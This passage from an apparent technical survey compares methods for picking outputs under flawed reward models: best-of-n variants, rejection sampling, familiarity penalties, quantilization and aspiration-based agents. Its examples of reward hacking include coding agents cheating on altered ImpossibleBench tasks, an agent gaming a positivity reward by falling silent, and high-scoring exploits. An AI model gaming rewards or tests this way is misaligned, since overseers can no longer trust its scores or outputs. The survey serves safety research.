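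Step 3 is risky if quality can change direction more than once as n increases. In the counterexample above, this step could choose two draws, although 100 would be much better. Computing the average for every n and choosing the n with the highest average avoids this problem. A more serious limitation is that, as with estimates of precision at the top, a few thousand labelled plans provide almost no evidence about an n of 100,000. The best n also differs between prompts, so using a single n for all of them is a compromise.

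Other methods use labels to tune something besides n. For example, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines a pool of models and uses a small number of answers scored with the true reward to set how much weight to give each model.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 draws, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the group with the higher average as the correct answers. If the other group's scores vary more, the rule estimates the n at which the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one, and stops there. They tested it with RAMO, a reward model with frequent reward hacking. Where accuracy fell with n, the rule returned more correct answers than ordinary best-of-n and used fewer draws. Where accuracy kept rising, the rule was no more accurate than best-of-n.

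The rule depends on correct answers scoring higher on average. If a model often writes an exploit with a near-perfect score, the fit may treat the exploits as the correct group. The search could then continue, and more draws would make it more likely to return an exploit.

### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-n draws n plans and picks one at random, giving a plan with score r a weight of e^(λr). When λ is 0, every plan drawn is equally likely to be picked. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the top-scoring plan.

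If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a moderate λ limits amplification. With λ = 13, the top plan's amplification levels off at about 13 however many plans the system draws. In the simple example, the average true value then settles at about 0.67, while under ordinary best-of-n it falls towards zero.

This protection depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose λ is 2 and an exploit scores ten points above the next-best draw. The exploit's weight is then e²⁰, or about 485 million, times that draw's weight, so the system will almost certainly return the exploit. Converting scores to quantiles before weighting them removes this advantage but also discards any useful information in the size of the gaps.

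Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They altered the scores so that the ranking was wrong only among the top-scoring summaries. Even when only the top 5% were misranked, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They needed the true values to find that λ. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0, which amounts to ignoring the model.

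Results in robotics were weaker. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined models that control robots from images and written instructions. As n grew, the selected actions increasingly had predicted scores that were too high. The paper tested four degrees of softening with 75 candidates on 60 cases, with ten repetitions of each. No setting was best for both completing the task safely and avoiding rule violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the overall benefit as modest.

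Best-of-Poisson, also by Khalaf and colleagues, draws one plan plus a random number of extra plans and returns the highest-scoring one. The number of extra plans comes from a Poisson distribution with average μ. When scores are evenly spread, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A designer can therefore use it to imitate a model trained with a KL penalty, without the training. Its only setting is μ, whereas soft best-of-n has two settings.

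Drawing n at random offers little extra protection against exploits. Each run is still a best-of-n search, so the average true value is a weighted average of best-of-n results and can't exceed the result for the best fixed n. In the simple example, it reaches at most about 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the best fixed n. Random n also amplifies the top plan by a factor of μ + 1, the same as best-of-n with an equal average number of draws. Setting μ well requires labelled plans, just as choosing n does.

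### Rejection sampling with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues designed a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which gives high-scoring plans an advantage but limits it. Any plan that scores below a cutoff z has no chance of being the result. Above the cutoff, a plan's amplification rises in a straight line with its score X:

amplification = (X − z)/β.

The designer chooses β, and a larger β makes the rule more cautious. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the cutoff z satisfies E[max(X − z, 0)] = β. This is the equation for Weitzman's reservation value, with β in place of the cost of a draw.

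The search works as follows:

1. Draw N plans and score them.
2. Use the scores to estimate z.
3. Go through a set of draws in order and accept each plan above the cutoff with probability (X − z)/(R − z), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first plan accepted.

This is first-acceptable search with a random test. Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. Then z is 0.8, the search accepts one draw in ten on average, and no plan is more than ten times as likely to be returned as it would be from a single draw. For best-of-n with 8,192 draws, the limit is 8,192 times. In Khalaf and colleagues' simple example, this β gives an average true value of about 0.75, which is higher than best-of-n can reach with any n.

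Among all rules with the same average score, this rule has the smallest chi-squared divergence from the proposal distribution. Chi-squared divergence is based on the average squared difference between amplification and 1, so it penalises a few very large amplifications more heavily than KL divergence does. A KL penalty makes amplification grow exponentially with the score. Huang and colleagues point out that imitating the resulting rule by rejection sampling can require exponentially many draws.

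They prove that their rule's loss stays below a fixed limit however large N becomes. With the right β, this limit matches the best that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. Quality can still fall somewhat as N grows if the loss starts below the limit.

The rule had its largest advantage over best-of-n with the weakest reward model. For Mistral-7B's answers scored by OASST, it improved accuracy by 4% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH relative to a single draw, whereas best-of-n reduced accuracy. With ARMO-RM, the rule's extra caution was a disadvantage. It improved accuracy by 53% on GSM8K and 91% on MATH, while best-of-n improved it by 64% and 102%. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best β but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well.

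The ideal β depends on the reward model's error and on how rare good plans are, and designers usually don't know either. Gui and colleagues describe *Best-of-Tails* as estimating the shape of the tail of the score distribution and using it to set the degree of caution. However, that shape doesn't show how many of the high scores are errors.

### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block argue that the chi-squared rule is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. Their method, called caution, lowers an answer's score according to how unfamiliar that particular answer looks:

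1. The language model writes answers to a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label them as right or wrong.
2. A small network learns to predict how the reward model represents each answer internally, partway through its calculation.
3. For a new answer, the prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, because the network has only learned to predict typical answers.
4. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

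They trained the network only on GSM8K questions, then tested it on all three benchmarks. The table gives peak accuracy, followed by accuracy at 512 draws.

| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

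The combined method reduced the decline on every benchmark but didn't eliminate it. Measuring unfamiliarity takes about as much computing as scoring the answer, and the system can do both at the same time. The designer also has to choose how much weight to give the penalty. On GSM8K, giving familiarity 60 to 80% of the weight worked best.

The method worked much worse when the network learned to predict random features instead of the reward model's own, with accuracy of at most 74.9% at 512 draws. Larger networks had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but ended with lower accuracy (78 to 80%, compared with 81 to 82%). A network that is too good at the task also predicts unusual answers well, so its prediction error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

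Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution works in a simplified setting where the reward model is wrong only about features that typical answers lack. Under ordinary best-of-n, average true value still rises with n but stays a fixed fraction below the best available. With caution, that relative gap shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't cover mistakes about ordinary features, such as an answer's length, which real reward models also make.

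### Why familiarity alone did better than the reward model

On all three benchmarks, the system did better when it ignored the reward model's score and returned the most typical answer. On the two harder ones, this also beat the combined method. The main reason seems to be that OASST's scores were unreliable on these tasks. In one example from Yu, Wu and Block, OASST ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

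Formatting explains part of the difference. The prompt required the final answer to follow a particular marker, and in the long answer it didn't. According to Yu, Wu and Block, most answers to easy problems were correct, but some were in the wrong format, and choosing by familiarity filtered these out. Formatting may also explain the 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, where random guessing should do better because many of the questions are multiple choice. The reward model may have favoured long answers from which the grader couldn't extract a final choice. If so, the drop partly reflects unreadable answers rather than wrong ones, and a simple format check before selection might have prevented much of it.

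Selecting for familiarity, by returning the most typical plan, is also harder to exploit by drawing more plans. A large n produces more unusual plans, some of which cause errors in the reward model, but this rule does not select them.

Returning the most typical plan works only if the model's typical answers are good. Familiarity doesn't measure correctness, so the rule favours mistakes that the model makes often. GPT-5 cheated on most of the altered software tasks in ImpossibleBench, so a familiarity measure trained on those attempts would rate cheating as typical and might give an honest refusal a low score. On hard problems, the correct plan may be unusual. Finding such plans is the main reason to draw hundreds of candidates, and returning the most typical one gives up much of that benefit.

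## Quantilization

A quantilizer draws its plan at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the proposal distribution. This makes any plan, however high its score, at most 1/q times as likely as it would be in a single draw from the full distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in 2015 for AI systems whose goals leave out something people care about. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A system that maximises profit might choose trades that cause one. A quantilizer picks at random from the very profitable trades, so it is unlikely to pick a disastrous one unless such trades were already fairly common among its proposals.

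### The guarantee

Taylor's guarantee involves four things:

- a base distribution μ, which gives each plan's probability under some process that people already trust;
- a utility function U, which gives each plan's score;
- the fraction q, which is above 0 and at most 1;
- a cost function c, which gives the harm from each plan that U overlooks. Nobody knows c, but it is never negative.

A plan's true value is U(x) − c(x). The quantilizer returns a plan above the cutoff score with probability μ(x)/q and never returns one below it. Plans exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability. With ten equally likely plans and q = 0.2, the two best each have a 50% chance of being returned. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser.

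The limit on cost takes three steps. Let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer returns x.

1. By construction, Q(x) ≤ μ(x)/q for every plan.
2. Because c(x) is never negative, Q(x)c(x) ≤ μ(x)c(x)/q.
3. Adding this up over all plans shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much hidden harm on average as the base distribution, wherever the flaws in U lie. To apply this to exploits, let c be 1 for an exploit and 0 for any other plan. If 1% of proposals are exploits, a 0.1-quantilizer returns one at most 10% of the time. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100%, so it provides no protection.

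Taylor also proved that no other rule P with the same amplification limit, P(x) ≤ μ(x)/q, gets a higher expected score.

1. Above the cutoff, Q(x) is as large as the limit allows, so Q(x) − P(x) is at least zero. Below the cutoff, Q(x) is zero, so the difference is at most zero.
2. In both cases, (Q(x) − P(x))(U(x) − t) is at least zero. At the cutoff, it is exactly zero.
3. Add this up over all plans. Both rules' probabilities sum to 1, so the terms with t cancel, and the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as P's.

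A rule that breaks the limit for even one plan loses the cost guarantee, because all of the hidden cost might come from that plan. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this affects rules that maximise the score plus a bonus for resembling human behaviour. These rules tend to settle on a single plan, and if that plan was extremely unlikely under the base distribution, its hidden cost is practically unbounded.

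### Hidden benefits

The proof fails at step 2 if a plan can be better than its score. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half do hidden harm of 100, so the average hidden cost is zero. If the harmful plans score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer returns only those. Its average hidden cost is then 100, although the formula gives a limit of zero. Tests that wrongly reject good programs also create hidden benefits, because they score those programs below their true value.

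A designer can avoid negative values by counting only harm, for example how much worse a plan is than doing nothing. The guarantee then holds but may be useless. In the example, the base distribution's average harm is 50, so the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 500, five times the harm done by the worst plan. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

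Carey worked out what happens when hidden benefits are possible but limited. If no plan's hidden benefit exceeds b, and the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most

k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.1 and k = 1, this is 10 if there are no hidden benefits and 55 if they can be as large as 5. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee, since any change in the probabilities could change the balance between them. If harms are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising the score, and not from a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1.

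### Choosing the fraction

Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, and the average hidden cost is 0.01. The quantilizer's guaranteed true value is its average score minus the highest average cost the theorem allows.

| q | Average score | Highest average cost | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
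| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

The best q here is about 0.14. At the best q, the guaranteed value equals the cutoff score. This is also Weitzman's reservation value, with the average hidden cost in place of the cost of a draw. If the guaranteed value is negative even at the best q, a cautious system should return nothing.

In practice, nobody knows the average hidden cost. A designer could audit a sample of 1,000 ordinary plans, but it would almost certainly not include a disaster that happens once in a million plans, even if that disaster accounted for most of the average.

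*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for an intermediate setting. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed reward causes a catastrophe, unless designers have specified the reward in astronomical detail. Ignoring the reward would be better than maximising it, but limited optimisation can beat both, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' law".

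Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that q can be too small or too large. Suppose 1% of proposals are exploits with the highest scores, the next 9% are excellent honest plans, and the rest are mediocre. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer returns only exploits. With q = 0.1, it returns an excellent plan 90% of the time, and with q = 0.5, it returns a mediocre one 80% of the time. If only harmful plans can score well, as on ImpossibleBench's altered tasks, the quantilizer can't return a harmless plan with a high score at any value of q.

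Armstrong also considered drawing from all plans that score within some percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre plans but gives up the amplification limit. If a one-in-a-million exploit scores 1,000 and no legitimate plan scores above 10, only the exploit is close enough to the maximum to be drawn.

Armstrong also suggested arranging the task so that good plans are common. The designer could ask for just one paperclip, give no extra score for more, and leave suitable machinery within reach. If one safe plan can then get nearly the full score, many similar plans probably can too.

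### Building a quantilizer by sampling

First-acceptable search is exactly a quantilizer if its draws are independent, it can keep drawing until a plan passes, and its threshold lets a share q of draws pass. As shown earlier, such a search returns each passing plan with probability μ(x)/s, where s is the chance that a draw passes. Setting s equal to q gives the quantilizer's formula, μ(x)/q. If several plans tie at the threshold, the system can pass each with the probability that makes the overall pass rate q.

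With an ordinary acceptance test, the designer fixes the standard, and the pass rate depends on the task. In the earlier examples, the search behaved like a quantilizer with q = 0.305 on the easier task and q = 0.0585 on the harder one. With a quantilizer, the designer fixes the amplification limit instead, so the search accepts lower scores on hard tasks.

If the designer doesn't know which score marks the top fraction q, the system can draw N plans, score them all and pick at random from the best qN. For q = 0.1, it could pick one of the best ten out of 100. This approximation keeps the exact amplification limit:

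1. On average, plan x appears Nμ(x) times among the N draws.
2. Each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the one picked.
3. The chance of returning x is therefore at most Nμ(x)/(qN), or μ(x)/q.

The average score is slightly lower than an exact quantilizer's, because some samples contain fewer good plans than expected. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, picking one of the best ten out of 100 plans gives an average of 0.946, compared with 0.95 for an exact quantilizer.

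Alternatively, the system could use 100 draws only to estimate the threshold, then search fresh draws for the first plan that scores above the tenth-highest of those 100. The estimated threshold is sometimes too strict, which raises the overall amplification limit from 10 to about 11.

*Quantilization*, a LessWrong forum reference page that predates current coding agents, calls quantilizers "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. This is too pessimistic for a language model that writes one program at a time, since sampling and ranking 100 programs is easy. Very small fractions are harder. With q at one in a million, the system would need about a million draws for each plan it returns. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer could avoid this sampling, but a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to do this an open problem. One difficulty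 is that nobody can train directly against an unknown cost function.

### Plans with many steps

Applying the rule separately at each step of a plan quickly weakens the limit. If the system quantilizes each step of a five-step plan at q = 0.1, a particular action can become up to ten times as likely at each step, so a particular sequence can become up to 100,000 times as likely. If the system instead draws complete five-step plans and quantilizes once, a particular plan can become at most ten times as likely.

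Quantilizing a whole plan usually gives a lower score than quantilizing each part separately. Suppose a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base distribution draws each number uniformly and independently. With q = 0.125, quantilizing each number separately gives an average score of 1.875 and can make a pair up to 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair as a whole gives an average of 1.67 and can make a pair at most eight times as likely.

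The looser limit matters when harm depends on a combination of steps. If each step does separate harm and the steps don't affect each other, quantilizing every step gives at most 1/q times the base distribution's total expected harm. Taylor constructed an extreme case where this assumption fails. A trading system buys or sells one share each minute, and under the base distribution both are equally likely. Unknown to its designers, another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the sequence as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but together the trades could form the code for a dangerous AI, which random trading would practically never produce.

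To keep a limit of 10 over five steps, a system could quantilize each step at q = 0.63, because 0.63⁵ is about 0.1. With 1,000 steps, it would have to draw each step from the top 99.8%, so it would barely select at all. Quantilizing complete answers therefore makes more sense for a language model than quantilizing individual words.

Sampling complete plans can take a lot of computation, but it is not always necessary. In 2018, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a quantilizing strategy in a finite model of the environment. In that setting, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

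Even choosing randomly among complete plans may not help if they all exploit the same flaw. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an environment in which one situation gives a falsely high reward and an agent can reach it by many routes, so most high-scoring plans lead to it. They propose choosing plans that get their rewards from different situations, so that one flaw can't dominate the choice. But their general method first estimates the value of every fixed strategy, which they consider impractical.

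### Finding a base distribution to trust

MIRI's announcement suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Such a distribution would also address Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work. People rarely delegate that way, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either. The argument is weaker if the base distribution comes from a coding agent that routinely starts other agents.

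Some objections to quantilizers assume a uniform base distribution. If every arrangement of the Earth's atoms were equally likely, for instance, nearly all of the top 1% would still be worthless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) includes these quantilizers in its analysis of decision rules that tend to seek power. Neither objection applies directly to a distribution of ordinary human actions, but both show that the base distribution has to provide most of the safety, because random choice alone doesn't provide it.

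Nobody has an exact distribution of human actions, so a designer would probably train a model to imitate people. The amplification limit is then relative to the model's action probabilities rather than people's. If a person would never take some action but the model takes it once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it once in 100.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why even an excellent imitator could be unsafe. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of a person's past behaviour and favours simple ones. One explanation is that the person will act normally until some event happens for the first time, then do whatever earns the most reward. Past behaviour can't rule this out, so the imitator gives it some probability.

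An agent whose KL divergence from this imitator is limited can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and then switch to behavior that gets near-maximal reward. The switch adds a fixed amount to the divergence, however long the agent acts afterwards. More training data hardly helps, because such events keep happening.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to play a teacher, with Mixtral playing the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral. They capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

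The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few silent turns, after which silence was the predictable continuation. A language model judge preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this, so they argue the agent had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

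Those allowances are much looser than a typical quantilizer's. An amplification limit of 1/q keeps KL divergence to at most log(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. A quantilizer would need a q of about one in 22,000 to reach 10 nats, and one in 485 million to reach 20. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how a 0.1-quantilizer would behave, although the gap between the imitator and the person would affect that quantilizer too.

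Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one of the models is right, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it. A quantilizer's limit relative to this imitator would then also hold relative to the person.

The probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. The chance of asking falls towards zero over time. However, computing the exact imitator is infeasible. A handful of trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because they might miss the model that matters.

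### Rare disasters and rare successes

A trusted base distribution may still contain disasters. Suppose people cause a disaster in one of every billion decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer could cause one in every ten million. Over a million decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would be up to about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the people it imitates. A designer who plans to use the system many times therefore needs a larger q, a safer base distribution or additional checks.

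The problem can be much more immediate for coding agents like those that cheated in ImpossibleBench. If exploits make up more than a tenth of the proposals on a task and get the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer returns only exploits.

Tasks that people almost never complete create the opposite problem. If the base distribution solves a task once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer solves it at most once in 100,000. Solving it reliably would require a q of about one in a million. At that q, any disaster that happens at least once in a million ordinary attempts could happen every time without violating the guarantee.

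Improving the base distribution is a better response than shrinking q. If the base distribution comes from a more skilled person or model that succeeds once in 20 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 can succeed every time, provided the successes score highest. It makes no harmful plan more than 20 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI also mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designer limits the system's effects only within a particular domain.

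Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asked about excluding the highest-scoring plans. A system could draw from the top 1% but leave out the top 0.01%, where exploits might be concentrated. This raises the amplification limit only from 100 to about 101. One commenter agreed that this would work for a modest task such as stacking blocks, if most disasters were at the extreme top and plans at the 99th percentile were good enough. On a harder task, the successful plans may be among those excluded.

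Another reply pointed out that a designer who knew the exact distributions of true value and error could calculate the best percentile and always choose a plan there. But small mistakes about the errors can shift that percentile considerably. Always choosing the same plan would also remove the limit on how much its probability can be amplified.

In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey lists four conditions under which the rule would be useful:

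- doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough;
- the score and the demonstrations together contain everything important about the task;
- the system doesn't reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that the score overlooks;
- scores rise steeply enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile.

These assumptions are more plausible for a well-tested software repair than for an AI acting freely in the world. Carey doubts that hidden benefits are limited when actions can have complex effects on the distant future.

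### Experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization in small grids where an agent could move between tiles or stay put. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Each grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The quantilizing agent explored the grid, then picked at random from the tiles where it had observed a reward at or above a set threshold. The researchers compared this agent with Q-learning, which learns to maximise reward, and with a softened version of Q-learning that chooses more randomly. The table gives average true reward after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs.

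| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softened Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the false tile. The quantilizers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent settles on a single tile. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so an ideal agent would average about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 whichever threshold it used. The large differences between thresholds with one goal tile therefore probably come from how the agents learned and explored.

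Their theorem indicates how well the method could work in larger environments. If rewards are false in at most 0.1% of situations, high true rewards are common enough, and the agent can stay in any situation it likes, it loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward. This version treats every situation above a reward threshold as acceptable and picks one uniformly at random. It relies on false rewards being rare rather than on a trusted source of plans.

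Softening the choice between actions does not give the same protection. In another example, only one of 100 actions leads to an honest reward, and the other 99 lead to a slightly higher false one. Choosing uniformly among the actions gets the false reward 99% of the time, while choosing uniformly between the two outcomes gets it half the time.

Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three games. Each had a flawed score:

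- Mountain Car, where a car has to reach a finish line on a hill. The score rewarded being far to the right, so an optimiser could stay on the hill without finishing.
- Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward. The score rewarded leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over.
- Video Pinball, where the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as unwanted.

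People had recorded 901, 3,835 and 380 attempts respectively. For each quantilizer, Carey selected the top-scoring fraction and trained a neural network to imitate it. All the quantilizers had better true performance than the optimisers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the attempts, but larger fractions brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

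The theoretical case for quantilization was strongest in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where hidden benefits were impossible. But the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and the trained networks only approximated one. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but optimisation was the only baseline it beat in all three games.

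Some methods for language models draw on Simon's thresholds instead of Taylor's fractions. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that an answer need not have the best score on every quality. Its method requires secondary qualities, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. Designers can set this threshold by checking how often GPT-4 prefers answers with different scores.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) applies a similar threshold while a model is reasoning. The share of safe responses rises sharply near the threshold, then levels off at about 90%, which is a good reason not to maximise the safety score. But about one in ten responses above the threshold is still unsafe, and a stricter threshold would hardly help. A safety threshold also doesn't stop the system from favouring an answer that exploits the main reward.

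### Aspiration-based agents

An agent can also avoid maximising by aiming for a target range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver, 2024) describes agents that try to bring the expected totals of several measurements within a set of acceptable values, called an aspiration. For example, an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each limits the number of fruit and the total price. Buying 1,000 apples would miss the target, as would buying none.

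The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. In a simple case with one measurement, it works as follows:

1. For each action, the agent calculates the range of expected totals that it could still achieve afterwards.
2. It picks one or more actions and assigns each a target within its range, so that the average of the targets meets the aspiration.
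3. It chooses randomly among these actions with the corresponding probabilities, and observes what happens.
4. It sets a new target for the resulting situation and repeats the process.

Suppose the agent's goal is an expected total of 10. A careful route allows totals from 0 to 8, and a fast route allows 4 to 20. The agent could take the fast route with a target of 10, or toss a coin to choose between the careful route with a target of 8 and the fast route with a target of 12.

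If the coin selects the fast route, the agent's target of 12 is halfway between 4 and 20. Suppose the next situation is equally likely to allow totals from 2 to 14 or from 6 to 26, including what the agent has already gained. The agent then aims for the midpoint of the range it faces, either 8 or 16. These average 12, so the agent meets its original target on average without taking extreme measures to make up for bad luck.

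With several measurements, the possible totals form a shape with many corners instead of a range. Dima and colleagues approximate this shape using one more reference strategy than there are measurements. When an acceptable region doesn't fit inside the totals that an action allows, the algorithm moves and shrinks the region until it does. The preparatory computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, which is far smaller than the number of complete plans. Their proof covers finite environments where the agent can never return to an earlier situation.

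Unlike quantilizers, aspiration-based agents don't need a single score for ranking plans or a trusted base distribution. Many actions usually allow the agent to meet its target, so designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them, such as avoiding large changes to the environment. The agent gives its preferred action as much probability as the target allows.

However, the target itself doesn't protect against exploits. If the agent can get a faulty sensor to report ten apples, it can meet the target without buying any. The guarantee also covers only the average, so an agent with a target of 10 could get 0 half of the time and 20 the other half. The safety criteria have to rule out such plans, but these criteria can be flawed too, as with the added tests in Armstrong's limited satisficer. By contrast, a quantilizer's amplification limit holds even for flaws that nobody has thought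 of.

A designer could combine the approaches by drawing complete plans from a trusted base distribution and returning the first one whose predicted totals fall within the target range. If 5% of plans from the base distribution fall within that range, no plan is more than 20 times as likely to be returned as it is to be drawn in a single try.

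## The rules compared on the same set of plans

How often a rule returns an exploit depends largely on where exploits fall in the ranking by score. Suppose one plan in 1,000 from the proposal distribution is an exploit, and the acceptance test passes the better-scoring half of all plans. Let a plan's score be its quantile, so that a plan with a score of 0.75 beats 75% of proposals. The exploits could be in any of three places:

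- at the very top, where they make up the best-scoring 0.1% of proposals;
- spread evenly, so that they are equally common at every score;
- just above the pass mark, where they make up the lowest-scoring 0.1% of proposals that still pass.

The table gives each rule's average score and its chance of returning an exploit, both derived from the amplification formulas in earlier sections. "Random acceptable choice" here means the version weighted by the proposal distribution.

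| Rule | Average score | Exploits at the top | Exploits spread evenly | Exploits barely pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, no test | 0.500 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First-acceptable or random acceptable | 0.750 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 9.5% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
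| Fixed order | depends on the order | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% |

When exploits score highest, an AI using the loose pass mark is about 50 times less likely to return one than an AI using best-of-100 or the stricter quantilizer. When exploits barely pass, the selective rules almost never return one, so first-acceptable search is riskier. When exploits are spread evenly across the scores, a plan's score doesn't help predict whether it is an exploit, so every random rule returns exploits as often as the model proposes them.

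Best-of-100 is more likely than first-acceptable search to return an exploit only if the exploit scores above about the 96th percentile. For best-of-10, the threshold is about the 84th percentile. For the quantilizers, it is the cutoff, at the 90th or 99th percentile. A designer choosing between these rules therefore needs to know whether exploits score above or below these thresholds, which the test's overall accuracy doesn't show.

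First-acceptable search has the smallest worst case in the table, apart from a single unchecked draw. Because half of all draws pass, it returns an exploit at most twice as often as a single unchecked draw would, wherever the exploits are.

A fixed order returns the same plan on every run. If the search starts with the highest-scoring plan, it always returns an exploit when exploits score highest and never when they barely pass. A search that starts from the lowest passing score does the opposite. If exploits also make up 0.2% of the distinct plans that pass, shuffling the distinct plans once and keeping that order gives a 0.2% chance that the first passing plan is an exploit. That matches the average risk of first-acceptable search, but if the shuffle does put an exploit first, every run returns it. Because the order is fixed, checking the returned plan once is enough for all later runs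 on the same task.

### When exploits are common

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calculates exact results for a model with five possible outputs and two differently flawed scores. The best output has a true value of 0.9 and makes up 16% of draws. The most common output is worthless and makes up half of all draws. A single draw has an average true value of 0.31.

One of the scores overrates two rare outputs, which together make up 4% of draws. Under best-of-n, the average true value rises to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 would average 0.79, which is higher than best-of-n reaches with any number of draws, because the top fifth contains every copy of the best output along with the two overrated ones.

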